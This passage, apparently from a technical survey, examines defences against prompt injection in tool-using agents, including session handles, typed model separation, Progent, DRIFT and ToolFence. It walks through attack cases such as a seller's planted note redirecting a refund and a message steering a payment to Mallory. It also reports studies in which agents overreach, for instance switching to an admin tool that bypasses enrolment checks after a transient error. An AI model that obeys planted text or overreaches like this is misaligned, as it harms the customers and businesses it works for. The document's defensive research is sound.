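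These are small tests by ScopeGate's own developer. But comparing a value with a list is simple, so the greater risks are a wrong list and bugs in the surrounding code. The tests exposed one such bug in an earlier version, which accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") as a payment amount. NaN got past the ceiling because checking whether NaN is greater than another number always returns false.

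### Long lists, stale lists and leaked handles

Listing a customer's order numbers in the schema works for a household with three orders. For a business customer with 4,000, the numbers alone would add about 48,000 characters to the text the model reads. The server can keep such a list hidden from the model, or issue handles only for the orders that a search returns.

Lists also go out of date. Mellafe Zuvic requires the list to stay unchanged during a conversation so that an attacker can't add to it. But then an order placed during the conversation is missing, and an order the customer has lost access to stays on the list. The shop can safely refresh the list from its database as long as nothing the model writes can change who owns an order.

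Handles are easier to withdraw. Miller and colleagues describe giving out a reference that points to an intermediary, which forwards requests until the grantor switches it off. Deleting an entry from the shop's table has the same effect. It disables every copy of the handle, which matters when one agent delegates work to another. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a system for such agents, records each capability's holder and purpose and tracks revocation, partly to catch an agent that reuses authority after that authority should have ended.

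A handle that works for anyone who knows it can leak. Most capability systems studied by Miller and colleagues keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, but everything a model reads and writes is text, so a secret handle could end up in an email or a note. The Model Context Protocol's warning that a handle is only a name applies to such handles. In the shop's design, the server looks up the handle in the current session's table, so `order_1` doesn't need to be kept secret.

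This check is still needed when identifiers are long and random. ZeroPath's *Automated Threat Modeling* examines AutoGPT, an agent platform whose chat sessions had random identifiers. The function that fetched a session normally checked the session's owner but skipped the check if the calling code didn't specify a user. A flaw in the operation for claiming anonymous sessions let a signed-in user take over anyone's session with one request.

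*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses a signed token to tie each capability to one agent and one session. In controlled tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Issuing and verifying a token each took less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is too little delay to justify leaving out the check.

Storage errors can defeat even session-bound handles. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1077* (2026) describes another Agno flaw, in which heavy traffic could make the software save one session's state in another session. If that state included the shop's table, C-311's agent could receive a working handle for C-402's order, so the refund code should still compare the order's owner with the signed-in customer. This repeats the check made when the server issued the handle, but it adds only one condition to a database query.

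Open-ended searches weaken both designs. A supervisor investigating fraud may need to search every customer's orders without knowing which ones matter. If each result comes with a refund handle, the agent can refund more orders after every search. The server can instead return read-only handles and issue a refund handle only after the supervisor selects an order. Even then, the search exposes the records to the model.

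### Passing only numbers and fixed choices between models

Handles limit which orders a call can name, but the model still reads the seller's note. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't take actions, while a privileged model calls tools and never receives that text.

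Earlier versions of this design kept the contents of untrusted text from the privileged model altogether. That works for displaying a summary to the user, but not for decisions that depend on what the text contains. Jacob and colleagues let the quarantined model send back whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. A date can be a choice from a list of time slots. In the shop, the quarantined model might turn a customer's forwarded emails into this:

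```json
{ "order": 0, "problem": "damaged", "refund_requested": true }
```

Here `order` is a position in the customer's list of orders. A schema between the two models rejects free text, so no field can carry a sentence telling the agent to export customer data. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, because a long series of numbers could encode a message. A single very large number could also encode one, so developers should set a `minimum` and a `maximum`.

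They tested the design on three tasks:

| Task | What the privileged model receives | Utility without and with the defence | Attack success without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8%, 22.4% | 31.7%, 0% |
| Scheduling a meeting | Choices from fixed time slots | 90.0%, 91.0% | 63.0%, 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | Bug category, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3%, 45.0% | 98.9%, 0% |

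The shopping agent had to find a suitable product for each of 500 requests. The attack was a review claiming that the right product was a banned substance. Instead of the reviews themselves, the defended agent received scores for each review's relevance and its support for the product, and used the medians. In the scheduling test, which simulated 100 pairs of people, the attacker emailed a request for the user's private calendar. In the test on 180 software bugs, the attacker asked the agent to create an unrelated file.

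The zeros are expected, since the planted sentences couldn't pass through the permitted types. The change in utility is more informative. Scores and time slots preserved nearly everything the first two tasks needed, but categories and line numbers can't convey the explanations in bug reports. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a suitable format for the bug reports.

The file numbers in that format work much like handles. Before the run, the developers' code assigns a number to each file in the project, and afterwards it converts the agent's chosen number back into a path. A malicious bug report can steer the agent to the wrong file, but it can't introduce a path outside the numbered files.

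Some text, such as a delivery note, has to reach a tool intact. In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) replace untrusted text with an ID that the trusted model can use without reading the text. On AgentDojo, this and their other protections raised a combined score for task completion and attack resistance from 27.84% to 55.67%. The text can still do harm at its destination. For instance, if an agent emails a web page's contents to the user, the email will include any fraudulent link on the page.

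Tighter separation can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes while stopping few additional attacks. *SPA* (2026) tests an agent that plans its tool calls first, with and without strict rules against using untrusted results in sensitive arguments. Without the rules, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks, and four of 949 attacks succeeded. The rules stopped those four attacks but reduced task completion to 29.0%, mainly because they rejected many of the plans.

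### When both orders belong to the customer

Suppose C-311 also owns ORD-10511, a coffee machine from a different seller. The kettle's seller adds a note to the kettle order, falsely claiming that the order's number is now ORD-10511. If the agent believes the note, it refunds 35 against the coffee machine, and the wrong seller pays.

None of the designs prevents this. The server has bound the right customer, both orders are on the list, and both handles work. With typed separation, the quarantined model could output position 1 instead of 0, and either number would pass the schema. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that false information can still mislead their system.

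Under the definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, this isn't a confused deputy attack, because the customer has the right to use both orders. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, consider what the attacker may do instead. In their definition, a program is free from such attacks if at least one of two conditions holds for every protected item:

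- The attacker's actions make no difference to the item's final contents.
- The attacker could have written those contents directly.

The kettle's seller fails both conditions. The false note determines whether the coffee machine order gets a refund, and the seller has no right to refund another seller's order. The agent is therefore a confused deputy after all, because it acts for the note's author with the customer's authority.

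Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker has to supply a reference to the target. Capabilities don't stop every attack in which the program already holds the reference and the attacker only influences how the program uses it. To prevent all such attacks, capabilities alone would need restrictions that Rajani and colleagues consider useless for almost all practical programs. In the shop, a comparable restriction would be to give the agent no refund handles.

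AgentCap has the same limitation. In its example banking policy, a capability covers transfers as a whole, so the model still chooses the recipient. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore add a check on where the recipient's name came from. With GPT-5.4, the full system reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 33.23% to zero, while utility without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the capabilities from that of the other checks.

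For a simple complaint, the shop can also take the choice of order away from the model. The customer clicks on the kettle order before opening the chat, and the server binds `order_id` just as it binds the customer number. The model then has to give the refund tool only an amount. But if the customer types "refund the cheaper of my last two orders", the model has to work out which order that is.

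## Can constraints be written for each task, and who should write them?

When a customer asks the shop to refund the cheaper of their last two orders, the right refund depends on the request. A fixed schema can't account for this because it is the same for every request. A task policy is a set of rules on tools and arguments written for one user request. It can permit a refund for the cheaper order today and reject the same call tomorrow, when the customer only wants to change a delivery note.

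Writing constraints for each task is difficult because every request needs new rules. A developer can't anticipate them all, a user may not want to write them, and a model that drafts them can make mistakes or be misled by planted text.

### Agents often use more power than a task needs

Task policies would matter less if agents reliably picked the least powerful call that does the job. Yang and colleagues tested whether agents do this on 544 simulated tasks in eight areas, including databases, education and healthcare. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it alone. Three were ordinary tools, and the other three had more power than the task needed, for instance by skipping validation or changing many systems at once.

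The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, and a second call would have worked. The agent had five turns. Using a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones counted as an overreach.

In one task, a user asked an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent called an ordinary enrolment tool, which returned an error indicating that the service was briefly unreachable. The agent then switched to `admin_force_entry_tool`, which bypassed the normal enrolment constraints.

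Six of the eleven models overreached in more than 30% of tasks, and the small open model Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%. Overreach became more common after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

In October 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* reran the tasks on eight models and found that the original score understates the problem. That score doesn't count a powerful call made after the agent has tried each ordinary tool, even though a retry would have worked. Kimi K2.5 overreached in 18.0% of tasks by the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one in 7.9% of tasks, but it completed 19.9% of them because it usually stopped after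 the errors and reported them.

Newer models still have this problem. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on related choices without telling them to use the least privilege. It found substantial overreach, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

Instructions help but aren't enough. The October study labeled each tool with its privilege level and told the agent to prefer the lowest. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but it still used one in 39.3%. General safety training is less dependable. Yang and colleagues found that training models to refuse harmful requests lowered one model's overreach rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%.

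These experiments score the tool's name, not its arguments. In the example traces that Yang and colleagues print, the agents call the tools with no arguments. Some of the categories resemble widening calls. Bypassing a safety check is much like choosing `force`, and acting on many records instead of one is much like dropping a filter. Qwen3.5-397B overreached in 45.7% of the tasks with a safety bypass but in 13.1% of those with a wider scope, and wider scope was the rarest category for nine of the eleven models. If arguments follow the same pattern, agents will pick elevated modes more often than expanded filters. The experiments give no evidence about swapped identifiers.

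### Progent's rules for one request

Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, checks every tool call against a task policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Shi and colleagues implement the conditions in JSON Schema, partly because models have seen enough JSON in training to write valid rules without further training.

Suppose the shop passes the customer's number along with the complaint about the kettle. In simplified form, the policy might be:

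```json
[
  { "effect": "allow", "tool": "search_orders",
    "when": { "filter": { "properties": { "customer": { "const": "C-311" } },
                          "required": ["customer"] },
              "limit": { "maximum": 5 } } },
  { "effect": "allow", "tool": "refund_order",
    "when": { "order_id": { "const": "ORD-10482" },
              "amount": { "maximum": 200 } } },
  { "effect": "allow", "tool": "update_order",
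    "when": { "order_id": { "const": "ORD-10482" },
              "mode": { "enum": ["preview", "apply"] } } }
]
```

The policy uses the same keywords as a fixed schema, but a `const` can now hold the one order the complaint is about. The policy rejects the search across all customers, the refund of ORD-10483 and the update in `force` mode.

Progent checks a call as follows:

1. It collects the rules for the tool in the call.
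2. If the arguments match a rule that forbids the call, it blocks the call.
3. Otherwise, if they match a rule that allows the call, it runs the call.
4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

Because of the last step, forgetting a rule makes the agent less useful but not less safe. By default, the agent receives an error message that explains the refusal, repeats the user's task and suggests trying other tools or arguments. A rule can instead stop the run or trigger a prompt to the user.

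A model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It has not yet read any emails, web pages or order notes, so an attacker who can only plant text there cannot influence this draft.

Some tasks can't proceed under the first policy because the agent discovers what it needs only as it works. After each tool call, Progent uses a model to judge whether the policy might need to change. Progent gives the model the call but not the result, which keeps text planted in the result out of that decision. If the policy might need to change, Progent gives the model the result and has it draft a new one. An attacker can influence this draft, so Progent checks it before using it.

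### Narrowing and expansion

Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A change from $P$ to $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and an expansion otherwise. Progent applies narrowings automatically and asks for approval of expansions.

The policy above allows refunds of up to 200 on ORD-10482. Here are three changes that the model might propose:

| New rule for `refund_order` | A call that only the new rule allows | Result |
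|---|---|---|
| ORD-10482, up to 35 | None | Narrowing |
| ORD-10482 or ORD-10483, up to 35 | `refund_order("ORD-10483", 35)` | Expansion |
| ORD-10483, up to 1 | `refund_order("ORD-10483", 1)` | Expansion |

The model could propose the first change after finding the kettle's price, and the second after reading the seller's false note. The third lowers the agent's maximum refund per call from 200 to 1, but it is still an expansion because the test compares sets of calls, regardless of how much harm each call could do.

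To find the call in the middle column, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For the second change, with order $o$ and amount $a$, the solver looks for a solution to

$$o \in \{\text{ORD-10482}, \text{ORD-10483}\} \;\land\; a \le 35 \;\land\; \neg\,(o = \text{ORD-10482} \,\land\, a \le 200).$$

The first two conditions come from the new rule, and the third excludes everything the old rule allowed. ORD-10483 with an amount of 35 satisfies all three conditions, so the change is an expansion. For the first change, $o$ must be ORD-10482 and $a$ must be at most 35. This contradicts the third condition, so no solution exists and the change is a narrowing.

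Between approvals, the permitted sets can only shrink:

$$A(P_0) \supseteq A(P_1) \supseteq A(P_2) \supseteq \dots$$

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. It holds even if planted text completely controls the model that drafts the updates.

However, the solver can't tell which expansions the user would want. In the earlier example of Alice's to-do list, the first policy allows only a search for her email. The request for the Slack summary and the planted request to forward the inbox both arrive in emails, and both require an expansion. Whoever approves expansions has to accept the summary and refuse the forwarding.

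Narrowings aren't always harmless either. Take the request to refund the cheaper of the last two orders. The drafting model doesn't have the order numbers yet, so it has two options:

- It can leave refunds out of the first policy and add the right order after a search. This is an expansion, so someone has to approve it.
- It can allow refunds on any order at first and narrow the rule to one order after the search. This needs no approval, but a false note in the search results could make the model choose the wrong order. The solver would accept the change, because the first policy already allowed refunds on that order.

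Monotonic confinement is therefore only as protective as the first policy is tight, and a tight first policy leads to more requests for approval.

### What Progent's attack rates measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with gpt-4o, a model from 2024, as both the agent and the author of the policies. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, it went from 70.3% down to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. They also varied how Progent handled updates on AgentDojo:

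| Handling of the policy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No policy | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every expansion denied | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy accounts for about 96% of the drop from 39.9% to 1.0%, so much of the benefit comes from writing the rules before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written or changed.

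The headline figures come from runs that approved every expansion. Shi and colleagues chose this to simulate a careless user, which makes the low attack rate more impressive. But it also means the solver blocked nothing in those runs. The 1.0% attack rate reflects how well gpt-4o drafted policies, even when it could see planted text. The 0% rate assumes a reviewer who never approves an attacker's address or unrestricted payments.

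A second limit is that a task policy can't restrict reads that a general policy allows outright. For the AgentDojo tests, Shi and colleagues added a general policy that allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. Progent checks the general policy first and uses the task policy only if the general one doesn't determine the result. If the shop allowed `search_orders` in this way, `search_orders({}, 5000)` would pass, whatever limit the task policy set. The tests mostly covered harmful writes, so they provide little evidence about expanded filters.

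Attack success rates would hardly reveal this gap, because two policies can block the same attacks even if one lets the agent search five orders and the other 5,000. *Ajar* (2026) observes that agent-security benchmarks report attack success and utility but not how much privilege a defence leaves open, and proposes measuring that as well.

The ASB result has a different weakness because that benchmark ignores arguments. Most of the remaining 3.9% came from attack tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Hand-written policies reduced the rate to zero.

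Progent also helped models that were already more resistant to injection. Claude Sonnet 4's attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. The relative reduction was close to gpt-4o's, but Progent prevented far fewer attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.

### Attacks on the policy and attacks within it

An attacker who knows about Progent can target the model that drafts policy updates. Shi and colleagues planted text that urged this model to permit the tools the attack needed, and also used an automated search for effective wording. They again approved every expansion, so any manipulated draft took effect unchecked. The attack success rate rose only slightly, which is encouraging, but the test covered just three attack methods and one drafting model.

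Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the least privilege the task requires. If a user asks for a good hotel, planted text can steer the agent to a different but legitimate hotel, and the booking will satisfy any reasonable policy. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo's travel setting before testing. In the shop, a policy for a customer who wants one of two orders refunded may have to allow refunds for both, in which case it can't stop the agent from refunding the coffee machine instead of the kettle. Progent also doesn't address attacks that alter the agent's answer to the user, such as by inserting a false recommendation.

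Progent also treats the user as trusted, an assumption that matters more for a shop than for a personal assistant. If customer C-311 asks for a refund on ORD-10483, a model that follows the request will draft a policy that allows the refund. A task policy limits the agent to what the user asked for, but it doesn't establish that the user was entitled to it, so the shop's server still has to check who owns the order.

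### A policy from a model, without a solver

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also lets a model write the constraints but relies on a model to judge changes to them. Before the agent reads any outside content, a planner lists the tools the task should need, in order. For each tool, it writes a JSON Schema-style checklist of arguments, including which values depend on earlier calls. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist catches a booking from London to New York, even though the booking tool is the expected one.

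When the agent departs from the planned sequence, DRIFT's response depends on what the tool does:

- If the tool only reads data, DRIFT allows the call.
- If the tool changes data or contacts a third party, a model judges whether the call still serves the user's request. If so, DRIFT adds it to the plan. If not, DRIFT asks the user, which the experiments treated as a refusal.

A separate component removes instructions that conflict with the user's request from tool results before the agent stores them. Li and colleagues added the parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo:

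| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan and checklists | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plus a model that judges changes | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plus removal of planted instructions | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Success dropped sharply on tasks that needed three or more calls. Letting a model approve changes to the plan recovered most of the lost utility but also allowed some attacks to succeed.

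Progent's first policy did not affect utility this much. One likely reason is that it generally permitted read-only tools, so it did not have to list every lookup in advance. DRIFT also allows unplanned reads, so an extra search of other customers' orders could get through there too.

Li and colleagues also ran Progent themselves. With GPT-4o, attack success rates on AgentDojo were similar, at 2.2% for Progent and 1.7% for DRIFT. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, Progent's rate rose to 9.4%, while DRIFT's was 1.4%. A filter that only picks a list of tools did better than Progent with that model, with 7.6% of attacks succeeding and slightly higher utility under attack, which suggests that rules on arguments are more precise than a tool list only if their author writes them correctly.

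Li and colleagues suggest that DRIFT works better than Progent with a weak model because the model's tasks are easier. It has to classify a tool as reading, writing or contacting others, and then decide yes or no whether a change fits the request, while Progent's model has to write a whole new policy. However, if DRIFT's model is fooled when judging a change, it can extend the agent's permissions without any further check, which Progent's solver is meant to prevent.

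Stronger models may draft better policies, but they still make errors. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that on AuthBench, a test in which models set permissions before a task begins, frontier models withheld access the task needed and also granted access it didn't need. The first error stops the agent from working, and the second leaves room for an attack.

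Open-ended work is harder still. Li and colleagues picked six AgentDojo tasks in which the real instructions were in outside content, such as a to-do list in an email. The undefended agent completed 25.7% of its attempts, and DRIFT completed 17.8%. CaMeL, an earlier system that fixes its whole plan from the user's request, completed none. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, every defence that Li and colleagues tried either let many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work.

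Drafting and updating policies also costs money. On AgentDojo, Progent and DRIFT each used about three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

### Fixed rules from developers and organizations

Developers can avoid a drafting model's errors by writing the rules themselves. Progent lets an organization, a developer or a user set fixed rules that apply across all tasks. Higher-priority rules take effect first, and a task policy can't restore a call that they forbid. The shop could forbid `force` for its customers' agent and block refunds above 200, and neither a planted note nor a mistaken approval could override those rules.

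Like fixed schemas, these rules can't adapt to the task, so they work best as outer bounds, with a task policy that allows a smaller set of calls within them. Because of the order in which Progent applies rules, an unconditional permission in the fixed rules overrides any narrower condition in the task policy, so developers should use the fixed rules mainly to forbid calls.

Developers can go further if they know in advance what kinds of task their agent will handle. For AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote one policy for each AgentDojo setting. Each policy lists a few permitted purposes for every tool and marks the tool's sensitive arguments. Some rules require the agent to gather certain information before it can write anything, and others stop it from holding two dangerous permissions at once. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the policies before testing and used the same ones for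 every attack, so they couldn't adjust the rules to fit particular injections.

However, they could see the benchmark's user tasks while writing the policies. A shop whose customers keep making the same few requests could write its policies this way too. The developer of a general assistant has no list of tasks to work from, and rules written for known tasks would probably block more of the unexpected ones.

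### Rules that users write

Users could write the constraints, since they know what they want. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned work, and the other seven went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

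One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Group | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts that people approved |
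|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User sets four rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People who set rules saw fewer prompts, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent on the rules.

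Participants mostly chose to be asked rather than decide in advance, setting 114 of 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran automatically.

The coarse categories explain some of this. A person who wants the assistant to pay for a taxi but not for a lounge pass can't express that with one rule about spending. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, even though every action that involved it was an overreach. "Never" would have blocked no useful work, but they couldn't have known that when they set the rule.

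The study doesn't show that people are careless with real money, because the day was simulated and nothing was at stake. Some participants may also have wanted the extra help. In the rule-writing group, 31 people saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight, and all of them approved it. Yan also added participants only to that group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

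Yan suggests that narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data might help people decide in advance. Most of these are constraints on arguments, such as "spend up to $40 on taxis". The study didn't test these narrower rules, and they would take more effort to write.

Plain-language rules also have to be matched to actual tools. Yan built a system in which a model reads a tool's name, description and argument schema and assigns the tool to categories. In a simulation with "never" rules, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category. The model classifies each tool once and doesn't look at the arguments of individual calls, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of a flexible tool from a dangerous one.

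### How much approval can people handle?

Progent needs someone to judge expansions, and Yan's results suggest being careful about who does it. Although the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the participants in the second group, they approved nearly half of them. That approval rate may not apply to attacks, because an attacker's payment to an unknown account might look more suspicious than a lounge pass.

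Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates were expansions, and take this as a sign that the burden on users is low. But that burden depends on how many updates a task involves. If each update independently had a 6% chance of being an expansion, about 27% of tasks with five updates would need at least one approval ($1 - 0.94^5 \approx 0.27$). The general permission for read-only tools may also have lowered the 6% figure, because an agent that can already read everything needs no approval to read more.

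*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of five commercial agents and 21 papers and open-source systems, found that the commercial agents tend to offer either constant permission requests or review by a model that users can't always control. Most let users change their permissions later, which few of the research systems do.

Zhou and Zhang propose several ways to ask users for approval less often. An agent can look for another plan that fits its existing permissions before it requests new ones. A system can reuse an approval while its conditions still hold, and combine related calls into one clearly limited request. It should also distinguish choices within the existing permissions from extensions of them. If the user has allowed the agent to send a report to a partner's contact, it can look up the address in a trusted directory without asking again. Sending a copy to somebody else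 because a document contains that instruction would require a new permission.

Progent similarly lets a developer approve expansions automatically for tools that read only trusted data, deny them for the most dangerous tools, and send the rest to a person. Denying every expansion gave the lowest attack rate of the fully automatic settings, so that is a sensible default where the first policy usually covers the task.

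In a shop, the right person to ask also depends on the expansion. A customer can confirm which of their own orders they meant, but has no authority to approve a refund above the shop's ceiling or the use of `force`. Those requests should go to a supervisor.

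## How can a check tell a right value from a wrong one of the same form?

A user asks a payment agent to pay $100 to BillPay. While working on this, the agent reads a message with instructions to pay Mallory instead. It could now make either of these calls:

```python
send_money("BillPay", 100)
send_money("Mallory", 100)
```

A fixed schema accepts both calls because the tool is permitted, the amount is right and both recipients are well-formed names. But BillPay came from the user, and Mallory came from a stranger's message. A provenance binding is a rule that an argument's value must come from a named trusted source, such as the user's request.

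When the request names the recipient, such as BillPay, a task policy like Progent's can allow only that recipient. Users often name a place to look instead, as in "pay the bill in this file". Nobody can list the recipient before the agent opens the file, but a provenance binding can require the recipient to come from that file.

Provenance bindings also help in the case where session handles failed, in which a seller's false note leads the agent to refund the customer's coffee machine instead of the kettle. The customer owns both orders but typed only ORD-10482, the number for the kettle. If the order number has to come from the customer's message, the agent can't refund ORD-10511, the coffee machine.

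### How ToolFence binds arguments to sources

ToolFence, the system in which Li and colleagues develop this idea, writes its rules before the agent reads any outside content. An isolated model reads the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, then drafts a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, its effect (such as reading data or moving money), the number of times the agent may use it, and a binding for each argument:

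| Binding | Where the value must come from | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Attested | The user's request, or a trusted record fixed before the run | The order number that the customer typed |
| Derived | The output of a named tool during this session | An order number that `search_orders` returned |
| Free | Anywhere | The wording of a delivery note |

The drafting model can make mistakes, so ordinary code limits what the model controls. The code takes each tool's effect from the reviewed list and overwrites whatever the model wrote, so the model cannot label a payment as a harmless read. If the model quotes part of the request to justify a permission, the code checks that the request contains those words.

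A second piece of ordinary code, the monitor, checks every call. For a proposed call $c$, a permission $p$ and the current state $s$, it allows the call only if

$$\text{StageOK}(s,p) \,\land\, \text{ToolEffectOK}(c,p) \,\land\, \text{BindOK}(c,p,s) \,\land\, \text{uses}(p) > 0.$$

The four conditions are that the task has reached the right stage, the tool and its effect match the permission, every sensitive argument satisfies its binding, and the permission has at least one use left. Here is how the two payments fare:

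| Check | BillPay, 100 | Mallory, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Pass | Pass |
| Tool and effect | Pass | Pass |
| Binding | Pass: the request names BillPay | Fail: the request doesn't name Mallory |
| Uses left | Pass: one | Pass: one |
| Result | The payment runs | ToolFence blocks it |

The monitor reserves the permission's single use before it sends the payment, so two simultaneous calls can't both use the permission. If the payment goes through, an identical second call fails. If the payment definitely didn't happen, the agent can use the permission again. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until somebody finds out whether the payment went through.

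Li and colleagues model all this as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as a process advances. Permissions and tool results sit in separate places. Reading Mallory's message adds data, but no amount of data can become a permission.

Now suppose the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill file. The recipient gets a derived binding, so the monitor checks that the proposed value appears in what the agent read from that file. It blocks a payment to Mallory, whose name appears only in a message from another source. It also blocks payment to anyone until the agent has opened the file.

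### Adding a permission that the first plan missed

A plan written from the request alone sometimes leaves out a necessary step. For example, if a user asks the agent to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive, the plan may include sending the email but not searching the drive.

When the agent proposes a call that no permission covers, ToolFence records the proposal and has another isolated model review it. The prompt that Li and colleagues print for this reviewer includes the user's request, the tool, its effect and the required source of each argument, but not the proposed values. For instance, the reviewer might have to decide whether the task justifies a payment to an account that the user named, without seeing the account number. The prompt also includes an instruction to refuse if the agent made up a sensitive value.

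Approval adds a permission but doesn't run the call. The agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks it in the usual way. ToolFence can reuse an approved pattern in later sessions, but the values must come from the new request or its sources.

This is a compromise between Progent's strict check on expansions and DRIFT's reliance on a model's judgment. ToolFence's reviewer can still be wrong, but wrongly approving a payment tool doesn't by itself let the agent pay Mallory, because the new permission has bindings too.

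### Attack rates on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's pairs of user tasks and attacks into 524 cross-tool and 85 within-tool attacks by comparing the tool calls each needs. Another 20 pairs have no comparable malicious call. Of the 85 within-tool attacks, 42 are in the banking setting, where an attacker often needs to change only the account number.

Filtering the list of tools substantially reduced cross-tool attacks but was noticeably weaker against within-tool attacks, as expected of a defence that ignores arguments. ToolFence kept the rates of both kinds of attack at or near zero.

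The main comparison covers four benchmarks. MCPTox contains 150 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, introduce a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. These are the results for agents running Qwen3-max:

| Attack success rate | No defence | Tool filter | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
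| ASB | 40.2% | 15.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 40.4% | 29.4% |

With no attack, ToolFence lowered utility on AgentDojo from 66.3% to 64.3%, while the tool filter lowered it to 48.3%. Under attack, ToolFence raised utility from 55.2% to 62.1%, since an agent that avoids the attacker's task is more likely to finish the user's.

These results come from ToolFence's own developers, in a manuscript dated 21 November 2026, and nobody else has yet published a test of the system. For Qwen3-max, the paper reports 108 percentages on ASB, MCPTox and AgentLAB, and in 107 of them the digit after the decimal point is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Measured percentages would normally give about 43. The same pattern is weaker in the AgentDojo figures, at 26 of 36. The paper's description of its scoring doesn't explain this, so the exact figures deserve little trust until somebody reruns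 the tests.

### How much of the protection comes from the bindings?

Li and colleagues removed parts of ToolFence one at a time and tested each version on ASB with Llama3.3-70B:

| Version | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Model reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 0 |
| Full ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 0.9 |
| Without argument bindings | 24.0% | 45.0% | 0.7 |
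| Without permissions added during the task | 4.8% | 35.8% | 0 |
| A model judges every call instead | 7.0% | 42.0% | 2.8 |

The bindings account for about half of the total reduction in the attack rate. The other checks alone lower it from 45.4% to 24.0%, and adding the bindings lowers it to 5.1%. The bindings barely reduce utility. Reviewing missing permissions greatly improves utility but has little effect on security.

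The ablation is less informative about within-tool attacks than Li and colleagues suggest, because ASB's scoring normally ignores arguments. Bindings can block a call to an attacker's tool when its arguments come from the wrong place, which is different from catching a swapped recipient in an expected payment. Repeating the ablation on the 85 within-tool pairs would test this more directly.

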